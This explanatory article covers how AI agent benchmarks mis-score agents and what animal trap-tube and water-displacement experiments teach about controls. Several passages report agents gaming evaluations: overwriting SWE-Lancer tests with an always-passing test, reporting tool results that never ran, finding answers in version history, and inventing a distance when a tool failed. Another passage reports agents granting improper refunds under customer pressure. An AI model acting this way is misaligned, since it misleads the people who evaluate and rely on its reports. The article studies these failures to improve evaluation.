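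The maintainers have fixed many tasks since then, but the airline domain still has this weakness. In March 2026 Barres and colleagues released τ³-Bench, which includes corrected versions of the older tasks and tighter criteria. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring changes. Retail tasks can now include statements about the conversation for a model to judge, although 72 of the 112 tasks scored this way have none. Airline tasks still use only the database check and the check for required information. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the τ²-bench airline tasks, has a model judge whether the agent followed the policy but doesn't count that judgement in the score. An idle agent should therefore still pass any airline task that requires no change and no information. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the idle agent, so its current pass rate is unknown.

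The idle agent test was part of a broader project in which Zhu and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and earlier reports of flaws, and wrote a checklist that has 43 items according to ddkang. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability in question, and that the grader should record a pass only if the agent solved the task. For graders that compare states, the checklist recommends accepting every correct end state, checking for unwanted changes elsewhere, and avoiding tasks that trivial changes can satisfy. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws under the first requirement and seven under the second.

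In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any work by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that leading agents got their scores this way. Grading errors can also make scores too low. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to real websites had broken the grading of 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

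### Results from tools that never ran

Some agents report results without running any tool, and a grader that reads only the final answer may pass them. Gurram tested for such invented results in 13 agents built on models from 2025 and earlier. The share of attempts with invented results ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for the open model Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably too low, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

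The scaffold caused many of the attempts in which no tool ran. It accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, then ended the attempt before running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 attempts in which a proprietary model ran no tool. The open model Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of attempts with this scaffold and in 93.5% with its native function-calling format, so the rates depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

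A lenient grader can raise scores greatly. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of 306 attempts, yet it scored 63.4% with a grader that looked for a few words of the reference text. Gurram's own grader, which uses the record of the tool calls, gave the same attempts 5.6%. If the reference is "Weather analysis for Mumbai", the word-matching grader passes an invented forecast as long as it mentions Mumbai.

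Human graders can make this mistake too. Three annotators graded 100 attempts and agreed closely with one another, but they saw only the same vague references. They disagreed with Gurram's grader on 18 attempts. The tool results supported the grader in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were unclear. Unless human graders see what the tools returned, as the experts in the four-benchmark audit did, their agreement is weak evidence that their grades are correct.

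The choice of grader can also hide an experiment's result. Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value and compared the outcome with an unaltered attempt at the same task. The error rate rose by 22.0 points according to the grader that checked the tools, but by only 2.5 points according to a panel of three model judges. The panel had marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong without the change, so it registered few new errors.

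### What the logs reveal

A log is the full record of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and what they returned. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which logs showed that a score was misleading. Some scores were too high because some coding agents had found the finished repair in a project's version history, and some web agents had found the benchmark's answers online. Others were too low. For example, one benchmark accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

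Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two language models to judge from the logs whether each attempt deserved to pass, and checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer contradicted the policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to pass five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

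They take this to show that the flawed tasks had hidden the agents' ability. But the figures imply that agents passed all five attempts at a removed task only about 1.6% of the time, so removing those tasks was bound to roughly double the average. The search also began with tasks that agents failed, which makes it better at finding wrongly failed attempts than wrongly passed ones. Still, there is good evidence that the tasks were flawed. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of them, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the faulty ones and supplies the scores for the main leaderboard.

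The logs also showed differences between agents that the corrected score didn't measure. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for passing all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Language models usually read the logs, so log analysis may have the same faults as a model judge. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend comparing the model's labels with human ones on logs that were not used to write the model's instructions. This check matters because agreement with human annotators in Gurram's results ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, depending on the judge and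 the wording of its instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with a definite purpose, which can be as basic as checking that the evaluation worked as intended.

### Passing once and passing every time

Even with a perfect grader, one recorded pass doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing all eight of eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This consistency matters to a shop that sends the agent thousands of similar requests, because every failure affects a different customer.

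Researchers write the chance of passing all *k* attempts as pass^*k*. To estimate it for one task, they make *n* attempts, count the *c* that pass, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contain only passes:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If four of five attempts pass, both attempts pass in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate for *k* = 2 is 0.6. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

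The pass rate alone doesn't determine pass^8, the chance that an agent passes a task in all eight attempts, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task on any attempt has a pass^8 of 43%. Another agent with the same pass rate, which always passes nine tasks in ten and never passes the tenth, has a pass^8 of 90%.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox project shows that a model can pass a task once and fail it on another attempt. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and staff services. Programs check the records that the agent leaves behind, and in 30 tasks a model also answers narrow questions about the final response. Li, Ko and colleagues ran every model 20 times on every task (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts, and it passed 47.5% of the tasks all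 20 times. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of its attempts but, according to Microsoft, only 25.3% of the tasks all 20 times. The Chinese open model Kimi-K3 passed 57.4% of its attempts and 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks on all 20 attempts, 334 on some attempts, and 45 on none. If it had the same 65.4% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about 0.02% of them. Some of the inconsistency on the 334 tasks may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can vary. The 45 tasks it never passed may be too hard for it or have a faulty grader, and more repetitions wouldn't show which.

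### How grading errors affect correlations

Chance errors make two benchmarks look less closely related than they are. They add to the spread of each set of scores but not to the tendency of the two sets to rise and fall together. The size of the effect depends on each benchmark's reliability, the share of the variation between agents' scores that would remain if all chance error disappeared:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first benchmark × reliability of the second)

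If the true correlation between two abilities is 0.8 and the benchmarks measuring them have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.63, or about 0.635. Measurement error makes the shared variation appear to be 40% instead of 64%, even though the relationship between the abilities is unchanged. With the same reliabilities, the correlation of 0.72 between τ-bench's shop and airline scores would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.91. A modest correlation between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure different abilities, unless their reliability has also been measured.

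The formula assumes that errors on one benchmark are unrelated to errors on the other. Systematic errors can break this assumption. If a grader adds five points to every agent's score, the correlation stays the same, but if it favours a certain kind of agent, those agents score too high on every run. Repeating the runs doesn't remove this error, and the error even makes the benchmark look more reliable.

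When two benchmarks share such a bias, their scores can correlate even if they measure unrelated abilities. For example, both might contain many tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing, so agents that tend to do little score higher on both. If this tendency accounts for 30% of the variation in each set of scores, and the rest is unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.30. Correcting for chance error would only raise this misleading correlation. The same could happen with two benchmarks whose model judges both give higher scores to confident reports.

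Such biases may partly explain why score format mattered so much in Desai and colleagues' comparison. Grading the same attempts by two methods is a more direct test. When Gurram did this for seven models, the rank correlation between the word-matching scores and the scores based on the tool record was only 0.14.

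## Other ways of passing a causal or tool-use test

Even when the grader is right, a pass doesn't show how the agent solved the task. Animal psychologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because they can't ask a monkey or a crow why it did something and have to infer the reason from the tests it passes. Their most widely used test of causal understanding is the trap tube. Controls that separate understanding from habit have been very hard to design, and researchers have also underestimated animals that failed a control.

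### The trap tube and the distance rule

The apparatus is a clear horizontal tube with a hole in its floor and a closed container, the trap, under the hole. The experimenter puts food inside the tube, to one side of the hole, and gives the animal a stick. The food comes out of the tube if the animal pushes it from one end, and falls into the trap if the animal pushes it from the other. An animal that guesses succeeds half the time. Researchers at first took reliable success as a sign that an animal foresees how the stick, the food and the hole will interact.

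*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) reports on four capuchins given 140 trials each. Three performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, improved, succeeding on 95% of the last 60 trials. Further tests showed that Rb had learned a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the food.

When the trap is in the middle of the tube, this rule works wherever the food lies, so an animal can ignore the trap completely. Suppose the tube is 60 cm long, with the trap at 30 cm and the food at 24 cm. The end farther from the food is at 60 cm, and a stick inserted there pushes the food away from the trap and out at 0 cm. If the trap is instead at 12 cm and the food at 18 cm, the far end is still at 60 cm, but pushing from there sends the food into the trap. Rb's success rate fell to 20%, well below chance, when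 the experimenters moved the trap off centre in this way.

In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found that two of five chimpanzees solved the original problem. Both also did well when the trap was off centre. One made a single error, on its first attempt, and the other made three errors in 30 trials. The experimenters concluded that the results favoured causal understanding over the distance rule.

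However, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (*Tubes, tables and traps*, 2008) point out that the chimpanzees could have followed another rule, "push the reward away from the trap". This rule works wherever the trap is and requires no idea of what a trap does. The causal explanation also doesn't easily account for the early errors. A chimpanzee could have used the distance rule while the trap was in the middle, lost some food when the trap moved, and quickly learned a different rule.

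### Traps that no longer catch anything

Experimenters turned the tube upside down to test whether Rb was following a rule of avoiding the trap. The trap then sits above the food and can't catch it, so either end works. Rb kept using the far end. Psychologist Daniel Povinelli's group repeated the test with four chimpanzees, and only one, Megan, learned to avoid the working trap. With the trap inverted, she still used the far end on 39 of 40 trials. The group concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

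Adult humans behave in much the same way. Ten students at a Californian university tried similar tubes with a chocolate sweet as the reward, and all of them avoided every working trap. When the traps were inverted and the sweet was nearer one end, they pushed from the far end on 36 of 40 trials. When the sweet was in the middle, they pushed from each end equally often. They apparently chose the shorter push, and Megan may have done the same.

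In a related task, the subject chooses between two rakes on a table, one of which would drag the food past a hole. Nineteen other students saw drawings in which the hole was too far from the food's path to matter. Depending on the drawing, 15 or 16 of them still chose the side without a hole, explaining that they were less likely to lose the food that way. Avoiding a harmless hole has no downside, so a person who fully understands holes may do it to be safe.

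These results make failure on the inverted tube very weak evidence against causal understanding. The likelihood ratio from the earlier worked example shows roughly how weak. If an animal that understands traps uses the far end 90% of the time, as the students did, and one that follows a fixed rule uses it 97.5% of the time, as Megan did, then one far-end choice has a ratio of 0.9/0.975, or about 0.92, which should hardly change an observer's opinion. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) accordingly says that errors on this control can't confirm an absence of causal understanding.

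Inverting a tube also changes how it looks. In *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) made a smaller change. They gave eight apes that had already solved a trap tube a copy with the trap still attached but no hole leading into it. Four apes no longer reliably avoided the trap, while the other four still avoided it on 78% to 92% of trials. Those four did not reliably avoid a black rectangle painted in the trap's position, so they weren't simply reacting to a dark patch.

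The division into two groups of four is less clear than it looks. Two of the apes classed as having stopped avoiding the fake trap each still chose the side away from it on 24 of 36 trials. One more such choice each would have put them above the usual threshold for statistical significance and in the other group.

### Two traps and a different apparatus

In a better control, following the wrong rule leads to failure. Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, used a tube with two traps, only one of which worked. Rooks, a kind of crow, had to move the food toward the harmless trap, so avoiding everything that resembled a trap would not tell a bird which side to choose. Seven of eight rooks solved this quickly.

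The birds could still have learned what the parts marking the safe side looked like. The experimenters therefore gave the seven successful rooks further tubes that worked on the same principles but didn't share those visual cues. Only one rook did well. In Tebbich, Seed and colleagues (2007), *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, three of seven rooks solved the original one-trap tube, and according to Martin-Ordas and colleagues, none of them passed the two-trap transfer tests.

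New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, did better when the apparatus changed. Three of six solved a trap tube within 150 trials. Those three also solved a trap table, which looks quite different, while the birds that had failed the tube failed the table too. This fits the idea that the successful crows had learned something general about holes. But every crow did the tube before the table, so it is hard to tell whether the successful birds carried over a causal principle, as van Horik and Emery (2016) point out in *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*.

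The same crows had trouble with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base and so worked as a trap. On Taylor's (2020) interpretation, they knew that food is lost at a hole but didn't infer that gravity was the cause. If this is right, their rule was general enough to work on a table but too narrow for a slightly different tube.

Van Horik and Emery gave eight parrots two tasks, varying the order. In one task, the birds chose between two identical food trays, one behind a wide gap and the other behind a narrow gap. In the other task, the gaps were equal and the trays differed in size. Six parrots learned their first task, and four of them then passed the second.

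The standard for passing was lenient. A bird had to make seven correct choices in a row, or nine out of ten, within a session of ten trials. A bird that guessed would pass 2.3% of sessions (24 of 1,024 equally likely sequences). But the birds had up to 200 trials on the first task, and the chance of passing at least once by guessing over 20 sessions is about 38%, or 1 − (1 − 24/1,024)²⁰. Van Horik and Emery accounted for this and found that the group's success wasn't significantly better than chance on the first task but was on the second.

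| Control | Habit that it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trap moved off centre | pushing from the end farther from the food | the animal may push food away from any trap |
| Trap inverted | avoiding a trap that can't catch anything | an animal that understands may avoid it too |
| Trap with no hole | reacting to the trap's position or appearance | avoidance still costs nothing |
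| Two traps, one harmless | avoiding everything that resembles a trap | the animal may learn what the safe side looks like |
| Different apparatus | a habit tied to one apparatus | an animal that fails may have missed the likeness, or found the new movements hard |

Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to the reasoning behind transfer tests in general. Researchers assume that a new task is similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it. Povinelli and Henley argue that nobody has a principled way of finding that degree of similarity. Their objection applies mainly to passes, because an animal that passes may have responded to a similarity that the experimenters didn't notice.

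### Twenty apes and two equivalent tasks

Martin-Ordas and colleagues tested whether apes that can solve one trap problem can solve another with the same causal structure. They tested six chimpanzees, six orangutans, five bonobos and three gorillas at Leipzig Zoo. One task used a trap tube in which the apes could either push the food or rake it toward themselves. The other used a flat U-shaped platform with food in the middle and a trap on one side. In both, the ape had to decide where to put a stick and then move the food away from the trap. Half the apes started with the tube and half with the platform, and nearly all had 36 trials on both.

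| | Solved the tube | Did not solve the tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the platform | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Did not solve the platform | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Five apes solved both tasks, close to the 12 × 8/20 = 4.8 expected if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.13. A chimpanzee called Trudi was right on all 36 platform trials but on only 21 of 36 tube trials, which is within the range expected from guessing. Viringika, a gorilla, solved the tube task but performed at chance on the platform task. Half of the apes solved exactly one task, so predicting their success on one task from their result on the other would have been wrong.

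With only 20 apes, though, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.54. Short tests also give unreliable scores, which lowers the observed correlation. Martin-Ordas and colleagues suggest that the apes may have understood each trap but failed to see that the two problems were alike, which would mean they lacked skill at analogy.

The later paper by Martin-Ordas and Call supports a middle position. It compares four trap tasks, including a new one in which the apes used no tool. An experimenter slid two upturned cups along a board, one across an open hole and one across a covered hole, and the ape had to infer which cup still had food under it. On the first trial, 22 of 31 apes chose correctly, compared with 11 of 31 when both holes were covered. Scores on this task correlated at 0.49 with scores on the trap table, and table scores correlated at 0.42 with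 tube scores. But cup and tube scores correlated at only 0.04, and platform scores were unrelated to scores on any other task. In a control where the trap had no hole, four of the five apes that had solved both the tube and the platform stopped avoiding the trap, while all three that had solved only the tube kept avoiding it. Success on both tasks therefore predicted the control result better than success on the tube alone.

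Results differ between tasks partly because the tasks require different movements. When experimenters placed both rakes on the trap table in advance, fewer than 10% of chimpanzees learned to choose correctly within 20 trials. When apes could decide where to put a single tool, 74% succeeded within ten trials. Voelter and Call, in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, report that apes perform much better when they don't have to use a tool at all. Low scores on the original table were therefore partly due to the difficulty of using rakes that someone else had positioned.

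### Passing some water tests and failing others

Because many animals never learn the trap tube, researchers turned to a task based on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher. Food floats out of reach in a tube of water, and the animal can raise it by dropping in stones. The animal chooses between two kinds of object or two tubes, and the experimenter varies which physical property matters. Jelbert and colleagues first trained six New Caledonian crows to drop stones onto a collapsing platform, then gave them up to six such choices, each with 20 trials.

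| Choice | Share of drops or choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| Water or sand | 76.3% |
| Sinking or floating objects | 88.0% |
| Solid or hollow objects | 89.0% |
| High or low water level | 86.8% |
| Narrow or wide tube, first drop of each trial | 56%, not reliably different from chance |
| U-tube | 48.9% |

In the U-tube test, food floats in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes. A hidden pipe connects the middle tube to one of the wider ones, so stones dropped into that wider tube raise the food. A coloured mark identifies the connected tube, but the crows never learned to prefer it. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that a basic causal understanding may have hindered the birds, because dropping stones into one tube does not normally raise the water in an apparently separate one. They also say that a bird could pass either by associating a colour with food or by inferring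 the hidden pipe. If these interpretations are right, neither passing nor failing would by itself count against causal understanding, so the U-tube is a poor test of whether crows have any.

Changes to the procedure reversed both failures. Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, noticed that the earlier crows had 12 objects to drop, enough to raise the food even in the wide tube, so a wrong choice only meant extra work. When crows had only four objects, enough for the narrow tube but not the wide one, they could tell the tubes apart. Logan and colleagues also moved the two halves of the U-tube farther apart and gave each its own narrow tube, and obtained the first evidence that a non-human animal could solve the U-tube task. The results didn't support the idea that the crows had inferred the hidden pipe.

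In the same paper, Logan and colleagues tested whether crows choose solid objects over hollow ones because solid ones feel more like the stones from their training. They offered both kinds on the collapsing platform, where only weight matters and both weigh the same. They say the results call into question the earlier passes that relied on choices between objects.

An animal can also pass by learning during the test. All the crows that chose between high and low water first dropped at least three objects into the tube where the food was too low to reach, and only then learned to avoid it. But learning from reward doesn't explain everything. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, found that crows quickly learned to choose objects that raised the water, but didn't learn when the link between object and reward was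 arbitrary. A bird that only tracked how often each choice was rewarded should have learned both.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Azure-winged magpies in Aesop's fable paradigm*, found a similar pattern in six magpies. The birds preferred water to sand, heavy objects to light ones and solid objects to hollow ones, but ignored the width of the tube and the water level, and the three that tried the U-tube failed it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the successes partly to trial and error and conclude that the magpies don't understand causality. Jelbert and colleagues had described rather similar results in crows as a "sophisticated, but incomplete, understanding". The two groups disagree partly about how much is needed before a set of successful rules counts as understanding, and more pass rates would not settle that question.

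### Self-control in dogs

An animal can also fail because of an ability that has nothing to do with understanding causes. In *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2016) scored 41 Border Collies on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. In one exercise, a dog had to leave a treat alone until its owner gave permission. In another, a dog whose leash was caught around a post had to walk away from its owner to get free.

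The dogs then attempted physical problems. In the on-off task, a dog could pull one of two boards. One board had a piece of sausage on it, and the other had a piece just beside it. Dogs with better self-control did better in the first 20 trials. In another task, the dogs had to work out that a football was too big to be hidden behind the shorter of two screens. Dogs with better self-control did worse on this task, but only in the second half of the trials. Scores on the leash exercise best predicted performance with the boards, while scores on an exercise with three cups best predicted performance with the football.

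The evidence is modest. The two main results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.046), and Müller and colleagues hadn't expected the negative one. The trap tube results don't settle the matter, because none of the 25 dogs that tried it reached 60% correct in the last 20 trials, so there was hardly any variation to explain. The study still shows that a supporting ability can raise some scores and lower others, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

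The study also tested whether practice helps with later problems. One group of dogs had received 12 toys as puppies, each for about a month. The toys gave them experience of gravity, support and relative size. These dogs did no better on the later problems than dogs that had grown up with ordinary balls and ropes.

It is similarly unclear why GPT-4o made the exchange call for Yusuf Rossi too early. The model might have lost track of the rule allowing only one exchange, or it might have been able to state the rule and still acted on the first item the customer confirmed.

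### The same controls for AI agents

Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, used a simulated trap tube to test reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. They proposed replacing the usual single test set with several, each changing the task in a specified way, so that a lower score points to the kind of change the agent can't handle.

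Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, asked language models, children and adults to choose a substitute tool. For drawing a circle without a compass, the options included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base, which would work. The models were fairly good at identifying which objects belong together, but they picked the useful object less often than the children and adults did. The ruler serves the same purpose as an off-centre trap, since choosing by word association gives a different answer from choosing by function. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

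Designers of tool-use benchmarks can borrow the two-trap tube almost directly. They could pair each τ-bench airline task that an idle agent passes with a twin in which the same persistent customer has a ticket that allows the requested change, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always refuses, or one that always gives in, would pass half of the individual tasks but none of the pairs. To pass the pairs, an agent has to respond to the type of ticket, or to something else that differs between the twins.

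The students' behaviour with inverted traps is a reason to be careful with the opposite kind of test. Suppose a researcher changes the shop's policy and software so that an agent may make several exchanges per order, and the agent still collects every item into one call. The agent may be following a habit it can't adapt, but one call still works, and a careful human clerk might do the same. Giving people the same altered task would show whether the behaviour is evidence of such a habit.

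The most important limit of the comparison with animals is that language models are trained on text about these experiments. The trap tube, the inverted control and the U-tube have been described in print for years, so a model's answer about where to insert the stick may be copied from a published one. The teapot question is now in print too. An experimenter can be fairly sure that a crow has never seen the apparatus, but has to invent a new apparatus or keep the test private to be as sure about a language model.

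Repetition, on the other hand, is far easier with software. Rb's best results came after 80 trials of practice, so they reflect both what the monkey knew at the start and what it learned during the test. A researcher can start a language-model agent from the same state every time, as long as the scaffold saves no memories between attempts, so its thousandth attempt involves no more practice than its first. Running more trials also makes the estimated success rate more precise. With 20 trials, the margin of error around a 50% success rate is about 22 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 independent trials it is about 3. However, a thousand runs of one model, like a thousand trials with Megan, provide a lot of evidence about that individual but very little about others.

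Developers can also train one ability, such as making function calls, without training the others. Crows in the water tests had some relevant training too, but only in dropping stones. A model may score high because it was trained on thousands of examples in the benchmark's own format, so its score is weaker evidence of other abilities than the same score from a system without such training.

The same control over training allows a much cleaner version of the dog experiment. Müller and colleagues had to compare different puppies from different homes, but a developer can take two identical copies of a model, train one on shop exchanges, and give both a task that looks different but also requires keeping track of an order's status. If training improves only the shop score, it probably taught the model something specific to the shop.

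## Whether success carries over to new tasks, tools and rules

An agent can pass a benchmark for the right reasons and still fail when something about the task changes. Researchers check for this with held-out tests, which use tasks, tools or rules kept out of the agent's training. A pass shows more when these differ more from what the agent practised on. For an agent trained in τ-bench's shop, success at a hospital's registration desk would show more than success with a new customer in the same shop.

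| What is new | Example, starting from τ-bench's shop | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The task | another customer exchanges other items | the agent can handle similar requests in this shop |
| The tools' names | the exchange tool has an unfamiliar name | it reads the descriptions of its tools |
| The tools' rules | an order now allows two exchanges | it follows current rules, even where they differ from those it practised |
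| The order in which tools depend on one another | finding a customer now requires an order number | it plans from the descriptions instead of repeating a learned sequence |
| The domain | a hospital's registration desk | its skill isn't limited to shops |

Only the rows after the first are evidence about tool use in general. The table is ordered roughly from tests that look familiar to tests that look strange, but how familiar a test looks is a poor guide to how hard it is.

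### One small model under each change

OpenAgent (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under all of these changes. The model had 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds a phone number from coordinates, and another finds a name from a phone number. Others calculate distances and ticket prices. Each question takes one to six tool calls. For example, to find the phone number of a named place, the model has to look up the coordinates first. Random strings replace the real names and numbers, so the model can't answer from memory.

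Lv and colleagues trained one copy of the model by imitation, on worked solutions, and another by reinforcement, with rewards mainly for correct answers. They describe both as reaching near-perfect success in the original setting, but their detailed results imply success rates of 82% for imitation and 91% for reinforcement, on 880 test questions about places that weren't in the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each change, averaged over the tools they altered.

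| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New places, same tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tools renamed with synonyms | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tools named with random codes | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Misleading tool names | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Changed price rule | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Redirection to another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
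| New domain (medical registration) | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

In the test with misleading names, a familiar tool kept its name, but its description no longer fitted the job and a new tool did the work. Accuracy fell by 32 percentage points for the model trained by imitation and by 23 for the model trained by reinforcement. In the redirection test, a tool returned an error that told the model which other tool to use. The imitation model lost 25 points and the reinforcement model only 2. These figures cover all 880 questions, many of which don't need the altered tool. Distance questions make up about 28% of the dataset, and the imitation model lost 24 points when its distance tool was the one that moved, so it probably failed most of the affected questions.

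The imitation model made some odd mistakes. After receiving an error message that a verification code had changed to 3, it inferred from this that one of two places was "the main point" and looked up a phone number. In the test with the changed price rule, it correctly gave the new discounted price as 0.1 times the original. But it then calculated the original price from a discounted price of 18.8 as 94, which fits an old factor of 0.2, instead of 188.

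Reversing the dependencies lowered accuracy the most. Where the models had learned to get a name from a phone number, for instance, they now had to get the phone number from the name. The tool descriptions explained this, but accuracy fell by 43 points for the model trained by imitation and 48 for the one trained by reinforcement. Both often behaved as if the old order still applied. After 400 training steps the imitation model got only 13% right, less than before it had any training, but by 800 steps it had recovered to 40%. The size of the drop therefore depends a good deal on when training stopped.

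By contrast, the reinforcement model's score fell by less than 4 points when the domain changed to medical registration. All the tools had new names and the questions were about clinics, but each medical tool corresponded to one of the old tools and the dependencies were the same. The same plan can work on a test that looks very different from training, so success in a new domain isn't necessarily stronger evidence than success with altered tools in the old one. The comparison of New Caledonian crows on a trap tube and a trap table has the same weakness.

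Reinforcement training didn't make the model robust to every change. When Lv and colleagues surrounded the request with irrelevant chat, the score of the model trained by reinforcement fell from 91% to 61%, while the score of the model trained by imitation fell only from 82% to 75%.

The models also had to recognise questions they couldn't answer. When a necessary tool failed and no other could replace it, the imitation model declined to answer in 0.2% of cases, down from 12.2% before training. The reinforcement model usually detected the failure but rarely declined. In one case it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its rewards to always give an answer, because every training question had one.

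### What each kind of added training repaired

Lv and colleagues then tried to repair the imitation model by altering 30% of its training examples. In some, a tool returned an unexpected message, such as an instruction to use another tool, and the solution was to act on it. In others, a tool failed permanently and the solution was to decline to answer. The rest had reworded tool names and descriptions. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of all three together. The first three columns give the change in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, so they look larger than the drops in points above.

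| Added training | Misleading names | Redirection | New domain | Declines when a needed tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected messages | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Unanswerable questions | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

(The paper labels the third column as reversed dependencies, but the untreated model's values match its results for the new domain.)

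Acting on an unexpected message and declining an unanswerable question appear to be separate abilities in this model, though both seem to involve noticing that something has gone wrong. Training one did little to improve the other. Practice with unexpected messages left the refusal rate at 1.7%, and practice with unanswerable questions closed only about a fifth of the gap in acting on unexpected messages.

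The separation is only partial. Practice with reworded tools helped with both misleading names and the new domain, presumably because both require reading descriptions. Practice with unexpected messages also helped somewhat with misleading names. The imitation model may have failed to refuse only because the original examples never showed a refusal. A model with broader training might learn both behaviours together. The table also covers refusals only when a tool is broken. The model could have learned to decline whenever it sees a certain kind of error, without getting better at spotting a request that lacks necessary information.

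Lv and colleagues checked whether the sandbox had caused these patterns by replacing the distance tool with a real map service and retraining the models. The results were similar. The evidence still comes from one small model, 12 tools and program-generated questions. It shows that training can produce high scores that depend on familiar names and sequences, but not how often large commercial models have this problem.

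### Twenty-one models and 22 alterations

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests more models, 21 in total. It alters 199 single-turn tasks from five existing tool-use benchmarks, including BFCL, in 22 ways that match documented failures of real agent software. The models are mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the only closed model is OpenAI's o4-mini.

The alterations fall into four groups. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered the pass rate by less than 5 percentage points. Decoy tools, some with the same name as the right one, typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Errors returned by the first tool call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40. For example, a model might choose a wrong tool because its name ended in "Fast" or "Budget", even though its description listed a higher cost. The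 models passed between 52% and 78% of the unaltered tasks, so the larger drops took away more than half of many models' successes.

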